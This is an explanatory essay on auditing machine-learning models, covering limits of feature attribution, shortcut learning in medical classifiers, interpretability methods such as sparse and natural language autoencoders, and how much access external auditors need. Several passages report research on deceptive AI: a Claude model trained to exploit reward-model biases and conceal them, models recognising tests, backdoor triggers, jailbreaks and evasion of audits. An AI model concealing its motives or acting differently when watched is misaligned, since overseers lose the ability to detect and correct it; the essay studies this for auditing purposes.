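Even if the methods agreed, they could still be unreliable. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study whether the credits these methods assign to features can answer practical questions, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's predicted risk.

A small example shows the difficulty. Two models predict default from income alone, and the four incomes below are equally common.

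| Income | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, model A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Predicted risk, model B | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

An applicant who earns 40,000 has a predicted risk of 30% in both models. That equals the average prediction, so the Shapley value of income is zero. But a rise in income to 60,000 would lower the predicted risk in model A and raise it in model B. The Shapley value also depends on predictions for people whose incomes are far from the applicant's. If model A predicted a 60% risk for people earning 80,000, the average would be 40% and the applicant's Shapley value would become −10 percentage points, even though the predictions for everyone earning 60,000 or less stayed the same.

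Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result for attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods, has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

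The theorem has two conditions. The data used for comparison must include some values outside the range that the question is about. The class of models must also be moderately rich, meaning that it can combine the local behaviour in question with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Then any test that uses only the credits satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

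Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that it reports no behaviour when the model doesn't. Each is measured on the model in the class where the test does worst. A test that detects the behaviour at least 80% of the time in every model that has it will therefore also report it at least 80% of the time in some model that doesn't, which is no better than ignoring the model and answering "yes" at random 80% of the time.

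Like the earlier results on how hard models are to explain, this is a worst-case result, and real models might be less difficult. It also excludes linear models, which explains why Shapley values could guide loan applicants in the experiment with logistic regression. As stated, it doesn't cover the lender's 500 trees either, because their output changes in steps instead of along slopes. But models A and B could both be tree ensembles, so the problem isn't limited to neural networks.

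To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the credit each method gave that feature had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

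One recommended method is to choose a precise question and then query the model directly. For example, the question might be whether changing ten pixels of a watermark by 5% moves an X-ray classifier's output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 queries will detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the method suits narrow questions but can't rank all 300 columns of a lender's data in every combination.

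### Influences that surprised the experts

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC (the same measure as the sepsis models' AUROC) of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system learned rules that people could read, and one of them was that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

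The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did so well that their death rate was below average. A hospital relying on a model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk might have sent them home.

Everyone involved knew what the asthma column meant, but nobody had expected it to lower the predicted risk. The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma column. They still decided against using the networks, because they could not know what else needed correcting. They chose logistic regression, whose weight for asthma they could change directly.

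Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used an additive model with a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

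*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, concludes that the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. The network's developers did not know this at the time because the rule-based system had not produced rules about these patterns.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They trained their own versions of recently published designs. The training data combined 112,120 images without COVID-19 from one US hospital with 408 positive images from publications and websites. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the diagnosis.

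On X-rays from Spanish hospitals, the models lost half of their predictive performance. Using simpler models did not help, nor did counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues first used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that show the patient's left or right side. A second kind of network, trained to make negative images look positive and vice versa, often changed the same edges and markers.

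Attribution maps can mislead, so the researchers also tested the markers directly by swapping them between positive and negative images. This changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

Testing at another hospital may not expose such shortcuts, because some work there too. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, which would help if more men than women had COVID-19 in both. Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast indicated the diagnosis in one popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals.

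Unlike the researchers in these two cases, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) could not identify the cause of the pattern they reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. The three main datasets contained about 680,000 chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 on images from the same source as the training data and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from other hospitals.

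They then tested one possible explanation after another:

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 or less |
| Several factors combined | Use age, sex, disease and body size | 0.65 or less |
| Bone density | Remove the information from the brightest parts of the image | 0.94–0.96 |

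None of these could explain the result. The networks also kept much of their accuracy on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. They usually performed almost as well on one ninth of an image as on the whole. When the researchers covered the regions that saliency maps had marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The researchers could not isolate any image feature responsible for the result.

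The experiment shows that the images contain information about race, but not that a network trained to diagnose disease uses it. Gichoya and colleagues think such networks do, because earlier studies found that their accuracy differed between racial groups, but they did not test this themselves. The result may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but not race. Their limited success with race seemed to come from known differences between the patient groups and did not carry over well to other institutions.

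The problem extends beyond images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. These input features have well-known meanings, but few people would think of them as proxies for race or ethnicity.

### Can developers find out by experiment?

A developer might reply that this matters little, because developers who don't know which features drive a model can run experiments until the answer is clear. They have the training data, can query the model without limit, and can retrain it with a column left out. An outsider with only query access lacks the training data, can't retrain the model, and may be limited in how many queries they can send.

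The medical cases partly support this. Researchers needed the data to find the COVID-19 shortcuts and rule out explanations for the race results, because they did both by training many models and altering images. The developer of a credit model with 300 columns could test each column separately and then all 44,850 pairs. Testing each pair on 1,000 applicants takes about 45 million altered records, which is practical for someone running the model on their own computers, but an outsider who pays for each query could not afford it.

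Retraining a model without a column can mislead developers about what the original model used if another column can replace the deleted one. Suppose the original model is f(x) = x1, and x2 can replace x1. A developer who deleted x1 and retrained would get a new model that uses x2 and is just as accurate, even though x1 had determined every output of the original. To learn about the original model, the developer has to change x1 in its inputs without retraining it.

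Developers also have to think of running the test. The makers of the pneumonia networks could have switched each patient's history of chest pain on and off and recorded the effect, and they had only 46 features to check. The chest pain pattern went unnoticed for two decades because no other model had revealed it. Someone then has to recognise that a result is wrong, which for the asthma effect required knowing how hospitals treat asthma. An engineer who saw that effect in a chart might have accepted it as a discovery.

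Outsiders can do the same work if they have the materials. DeGrave and colleagues did not build the published COVID-19 systems, but the images were public, and they could train one of their main networks in about five hours. They learned things about that kind of system that its developers had missed or not reported. The journalists who obtained Rotterdam's model and data could measure how much poor Dutch raised the number of people the model flagged.

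Developers often don't know at first which features drive a model, but once they have a specific question, they can usually find out more than outsiders can. This advantage comes mostly from access to the model and the data, which they could share with an auditor more easily than their undocumented knowledge of what the columns mean. The race experiments are the exception, because the researchers had full access and a precise question but still could not find the cause. The networks had learned patterns that combine pixels, and testing input features one by one does not reveal those patterns.

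## Can developers read the features that large neural networks learn?

Nobody chooses the features that a network learns from text or pixels, so at first its developer knows as little about what they mean as an outside auditor does. A chatbot turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, which its layers then transform. During training, these numbers may come to represent features such as the user's native language or the likely end of a rhyme.

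The obvious place to look for features is in individual neurons, the network's units. Researchers collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common. Early attempts often failed. For example, a famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, an OpenAI project that used a language model to describe neurons found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure, according to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata, who started the project. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons.

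### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must record whether a text contains code, French or a recipe. Each feature adds its own pair of values to the neurons:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recipe | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Drawn on paper, these pairs are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the two neurons' values by that feature's pair, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero. For a French text, the neurons hold −0.5 and 0.87. The readout for French is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The readouts for code and recipes are both −0.5, which become zero, so the layer recovers all three features correctly from two numbers.

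The readouts are wrong when features appear together. If the text is code with French comments, the neurons hold 0.5 and 0.87, and the readouts for code and French are each 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, their values cancel and all the readouts are zero. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If the features appear independently, two or more coincide in about 0.03% of texts when each appears in 1% of texts, but in half of texts when each appears in half.

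*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the toy model as

x = Wf and f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

where f lists the features, W is the table above turned on its side, x holds the neurons' values, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The constants b are zero in this example. Adding up the squares of all the entries in W and dividing by the number of neurons gives a measure of how tightly the features are packed, here 3 / 2 = 1.5 features per neuron.

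An auditor who studied neuron 1 alone would see it react to code, French and recipes. A value of −0.5 could mean French or a recipe, and 0.5 could mean a little code or code with French comments. Each feature is easy to read along its own direction, but neither neuron lines up with any of the three directions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements on their own, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, but called it "very unclear" what this implies for real networks. There are also theoretical limits on how many features a layer can hold. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear readout that must recover every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number of active features. Readouts that suppress small values, like the one above, can work with a smaller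 width when features are sparse.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and not neurons, someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this, in four steps:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and save the activations x from one layer.
2. An encoder turns each x into a much longer list of numbers z, with no negative entries and most of them zero.
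3. A decoder multiplies each entry of z by a direction it has learned and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the entries of z).

The first part of this loss penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or large values. The second part is necessary because different feature values can give the same reconstruction. Take the code with French comments, where x = (0.5, 0.87), and suppose the decoder has already learned the three directions. Setting code to 1, French to 1 and recipe to 0 reconstructs x exactly. Setting them to 2, 2 and 1 does too, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty from the second part is 2λ for the first set of values and 5λ for the second.

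The penalty can also produce features that the network doesn't have. If the decoder has room for a fourth direction, it could learn (0.5, 0.87). A single "code with French comments" feature then reconstructs x with a penalty of only λ, so training may produce it instead of two separate features when that combination is common enough. The resulting features therefore depend partly on how long the researchers make z and how large they set λ.

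The entries of z come without labels, so a person or, more often, a language model reads the passages where an entry is largest and writes one. Researchers can test the label by steering the model, which means adding the feature's direction to its activations and watching how the output changes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chatbot then on the market. It extracted up to 34 million features, and steering with them changed the chatbot's answers in ways that fitted the labels.

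One of these features became well known as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name gives "a false sense of security", because most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The label describes only the strongest activations. Steering has the same limitation, since it also tests the feature at unusually high strength. An auditor who found a feature labelled "deception" weakly active in a bank's chatbot could not conclude that the chatbot was deceiving anyone.

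### Tracing one answer

A label describes what a feature stands for, but not how much it influenced a particular answer. Attribution graphs estimate that influence by taking gradients with respect to a sparse autoencoder's features instead of input columns.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a natural language autoencoder in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. An auditor would want to know whether the model had ignored the tool, misread its output or tried to mislead the user.

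A feature's estimated contribution is roughly its value multiplied by the effect of each extra unit. In an invented example, an "ends in 91" feature has a value of 4, and each unit raises the score of 491 relative to 492 by 0.5, so it contributes +2. An "ends in 92" feature has a value of 3, and each unit lowers that relative score by 0.4, so it contributes −1.2, and 491 still scores higher. The same calculation then shows which earlier features raised these two, and so on back to the prompt. The result is a graph with features as points and estimated influences as arrows.

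In the real graph, "ends in 91" features were active while the model was still processing the problem, before it called the tool. The final answer drew on both this early result and the tool's output, but more on the early result. Another method of reading the activations found references to deception only at the moment the model made the wrong report. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

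The graph covers one answer to one question. It also depends on the sparse autoencoder's features, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that these can have unpredictable gaps in coverage. The graph won't correctly label a computation that uses a feature the autoencoder missed.

### Why two companies stopped aiming for a complete account

Templeton and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders can find meaningful features in a commercial model. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether such features were useful for a practical task, detecting users' harmful intentions from a model's activations. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations and learns its weights from labelled examples.

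The detectors learned from about 4,000 prompts to Google's open-weight model Gemma 2, some of them disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The hardest test used prompts from other sources and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The linear probe was nearly perfect even on this test. A detector that used a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

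A further test suggests this was because the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x, the probe also did worse on new prompts. The features did help to debug the data by revealing that harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on such tasks using simple methods without sparse autoencoders.

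Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They doubt that the method recovers a true set of concepts in the model, and are unsure whether such a set exists. By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had stopped focusing on ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports the change with an example from Anthropic, where researchers had found simple steering more effective than complex methods for studying whether a Claude model recognised when it was being tested.

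Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team's main focus used to be fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Both companies are among the developers with the most experience of reading learned features, and both still work on interpretability, but a complete reading is no longer their main goal.

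### Describing activations in words

Anthropic's newer method skips the list of features. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The first receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second receives only this text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, measured by

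1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the models on text summaries, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. To check whether the two models had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The scores hardly fell, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

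The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. Anthropic's earlier work had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 represents a possible rhyme before it starts the line that ends with it. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 did the same with "rabbit" before writing a line to rhyme with "grab it". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time.

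The descriptions contain many false statements. One description, about a text on Korean historical records, named a chronicle the text never mentions. Statements about general themes are more reliable than statements about details, and statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true. But the researchers could establish this only for statements about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. They have no comparable way to check statements about what the model was planning.

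The method is most clearly useful for finding things that a model represents but doesn't write. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions mentioned being in a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. These percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model recognises one. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed this recognition less often than the model's written reasoning did, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from answers thousands of tokens long.

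### Were neurons readable after all?

Several researchers have recently returned to studying single neurons. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in the early image network, and blames flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if each neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative values are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

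*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since even a vague description would rule out most random passages. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

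A neuron that seems to have two unrelated meanings may have a single effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron didn't include the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

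Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. The residual stream has to carry everything that later layers need, so there is more reason to compress it. If that is right, the two-neuron example describes the residual stream better than it describes the neurons, and an auditor could start with the neurons without first training an autoencoder.

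An auditor with a correct description of every neuron might still not know which of them together produced an answer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

### Do the methods already support useful audits?

The best evidence that developers can read these features comes from cases where a reading led to something researchers could confirm independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations showed that it represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it reached any plausible clue, such as the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they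 searched the training data.

A developer might tell an auditor that it has trained a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Researchers have also used neurons to test this kind of claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that most of the unlearning methods they examined appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who only asked the model questions could have judged these methods successful.

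A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. The training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. AI agents then audited the model and succeeded if they found the common cause of its odd behaviour. According to Anthropic, agents with natural language autoencoders succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, and agents without them succeeded less than 3% of the time.

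Sceptics can cite the same numbers, since even the better agents missed the cause in at least 85% of attempts. Sparse autoencoders didn't help reliably. They revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the motive behind them. The setting was also artificial. AuditBench compares interpretability tools with plain prompting to test whether such gains extend to other settings.

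Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe beat sparse autoencoders, and Shone and Dunlap found that trained classifiers usually detect harmful text better than selected neurons do. These results count against trying to list all of a model's features, but not against giving auditors access to the inside of a model, since a linear probe also needs the model's activations. An auditor who has labelled examples of what they are looking for can often use a probe. The more elaborate tools are useful mainly when the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for.

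More seriously, a tool can miss something that is there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed their autoencoder just before the middle of the deliberately misbehaving model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained other autoencoders two-thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but never the reward model. An auditor who had looked only at the later layer might have reported a bias towards chocolate but missed the hidden motive. Present methods can therefore suggest what is wrong with a model, which other evidence can then confirm, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is safe.

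### What developers have that outsiders lack

Developers can investigate a learned feature using the model's weights, its training data and internal tools. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, and some of the tools are now public as well. Anthropic has released code for natural language autoencoders, along with trained versions for several open models that are available to try on Neuronpedia, a public website for examining networks. Neuronpedia also has a demonstration of the J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present as an improved way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

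A well-funded university group could afford the main stage of training a natural language autoencoder for an open model with 27 billion parameters, which took 16 high-end processors a day and a half. Training one for the largest models would cost far more. The tool is also slow to use because it generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run the tool on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so even developers have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine.

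Training data is harder to replace, because developers seldom publish it even for open-weight models. An outsider with the same readings of Opus 4.6 could have guessed that faulty translations caused the Russian answers, but only Anthropic could search the training data for them. In the auditing game, agents that could search the documents from the model's first stage of training often looked for "reward model" and found the invented Oxford paper almost immediately. They did well with this search alone, and adding natural language autoencoders did not improve their results.

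Outsiders have neither the data nor the activations of closed models, and the lack of activations may be getting more important. An auditor without them can still read a model's written reasoning if the company shows it. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, outsiders can learn less from the text, while its developer can still examine the activations.

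## How much access does an external auditor need?

Companies resist letting auditors do more than query a model, because activations, training data and internal documents can expose trade secrets and personal information. Auditors who ask for more access therefore have to show what it would add. The debate has mostly been about the merits of each kind of access in principle, but researchers have begun to measure how much each kind improves an audit.

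### What queries miss

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their first reason is that auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. Guessing works badly for backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ candidates, and ordinary test questions will almost certainly not include the right one.

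An auditor who can only query a system also can't study its parts separately. If a company adds filters that block some of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, an auditor who gets a refusal can't tell whether it came from the chatbot or from a filter. This matters if someone finds a way around the filter, because the chatbot may have no safeguards of its own.

When an auditor can only query a model, the results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor chooses. A model can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning, and a developer who knows the tests can change how the model behaves on them without fixing the flaw. Explanations based on queries are unreliable too, and a language model's own account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer.

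Casper and colleagues' last objection is that queries reveal little about how to fix a problem. If an auditor can show only that certain inputs trigger a failure, the developer's main option is to train the model on those inputs, which may leave the underlying cause in place. In several studies they cite, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training.

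White-box access helps an auditor search more efficiently for inputs that make a model fail. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. An auditor who sees only the model's scores can estimate the effect of each number by changing them one at a time, which takes over 150,000 queries for one step of the search. An auditor who has the weights can compute all these effects, called gradients, in a single backward pass through the network. Text is harder because a word can't change by a small amount, but the auditor can still use gradients to help choose which words to replace. The auditor can also alter the model's internal activations directly, without finding an input that would produce the altered values. If the model keeps behaving well under such changes, the auditor can be more confident about its worst-case behaviour.

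Auditors without white-box access to a model can sometimes use an open-source model instead. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open-source model's gradients to build a prompt, then trying it on the closed models. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. Outsiders can therefore find some of the failures that white-box access would reveal, but an attack that doesn't work on the closed model is little evidence that the model is safe.

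Outside-the-box access saves time and reveals problems that are hard to see in a model's answers. Finding the right settings for a fine-tuning test can take an auditor weeks or months, but the developer already has them. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful content and child abuse material that others had overlooked.

Casper and colleagues survey what each kind of access lets an auditor do, but they don't test how much it improves the auditor's performance. They also want every audit to disclose what access the auditors had, since readers can't otherwise judge what it means when an audit finds no problems.

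### Why queries may be the necessary minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four kinds of access an auditor could have: to the training data, the training procedure, the trained model, or the model's "skeleton" (its architecture and the connections between components, without the weights). They conclude that every audit requires at least the ability to query the trained model.

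Their main reason is that the same data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models. Two lenders could train on identical data and get equally accurate models that reject different applicants, because they chose different settings or started from different weights. Records of how a developer built a model can therefore point to likely problems, but an auditor needs the trained model to see how it behaves.

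Facebook's News Feed shows what an auditor can and cannot learn from records. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists did not find until 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who saw the five-to-one weight earlier could have asked the company to justify it, but would have needed access to the running system to find out how it affected people's feeds.

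Black-box access also has practical advantages. It exposes little of the company's technology, and it lets the auditor test situations that have not happened yet. The test doesn't depend on the model's architecture, so an auditor can use the same file of invented applicants before and after a lender replaces its logistic regression with 500 decision trees. The test is also easy to repeat. A human hiring committee would be harder to audit this way, because its members would have to judge stacks of invented applications and might judge more fairly than usual because they knew about the audit.

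An AI system's answers in such an audit may not match its behaviour in practice, because a developer can use a different model to answer the auditor, and a language model may behave differently when it detects a test. Cen and Alur overstate when they say that a match is guaranteed, though they list manipulation among the problems their approach leaves open.

They also propose to treat an audit as a statistical test, which makes clear who has to prove what. Suppose a lender's approval gap may not exceed five percentage points. With 200 applicants from each group and approval rates near 50%, chance alone typically shifts the measured gap by about five points. A measured gap of two points would therefore prove neither compliance nor a violation, and the lender would pass only if the auditor presumed compliance. To prove compliance at the usual 5% significance level, the lender would have to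 supply data on about 1,500 applicants per group. It has no reason to do so if the auditor presumes compliance. New York City's law on automated hiring tools calls for "statistically significant" audits but doesn't specify which presumption applies.

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal what the developers intended, whether they followed good practice, or why they made the choices that harmed a particular person. The papers disagree about how often an audit should go beyond queries. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because auditors can't tailor a procedure to every system and still audit many of them. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more access wherever the stakes justify more scrutiny. A regulator responsible for thousands of credit models and an institute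 that spends months on one chatbot could reasonably follow different advice.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, test how much an audit improves with more access, and whether a company that refuses access could make up for it with something else. They replace the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that receives what an auditor would see and learns to give the audit's answer. They then vary three resources:

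- **Access.** The probe gets the model's output at the lowest level, then also the raw score or word probabilities, then one hidden layer after another, starting with the one closest to the output.
- **Data.** This is the number of queries and answers.
- **Compute.** This is the size of the probe, measured by its number of parameters.

They train a probe 64 times for every combination, each time with different random starting conditions, and plot the results with contour lines. Each line connects combinations that give an equally good audit, just as a contour line on a hiking map connects places at the same height. If one line passes through both "little access, much data" and "much access, little data", an auditor can make up for less access with more data, or for less data with more access.

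An auditor could not use this method on an unfamiliar model, because training a probe requires examples with known answers and every level of access. The results also cover only these probes, and a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

To test how well a probe could estimate fairness gaps, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for treating two groups differently and penalising others for it. The probe estimated each classifier's demographic parity gap using between 4 and 100 queries and the classifier's answers to them. Using a larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. For probes that were already fairly large, more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

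That makes sense, because the model's outputs already contain everything needed to calculate the gap. Computing power probably helps only in this set-up, where a neural network has to learn how to estimate the gap. An auditor who subtracts one approval rate from the other needs almost none.

A developer who wants a model to look fair could answer a query about one applicant with the model's decision on another. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with another 1,500 classifiers. For each query, the dishonest developer returned the model's real response to the most similar input that got the opposite decision with about the same confidence. They tested whether the probe could distinguish these replies from honest ones.

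They scored the probe by its AUROC, the measure used in the sepsis studies. In this case, AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random manipulated reply a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Suppose two manipulated replies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a manipulated reply with an honest one, and the manipulated reply scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

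With only the model's yes-or-no answer, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the probe's size or how many queries it trained on. A "no" contains nothing that links it to a particular applicant. The raw score added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added another 0.05, probably because it contains details about the applicant that later layers have lost. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

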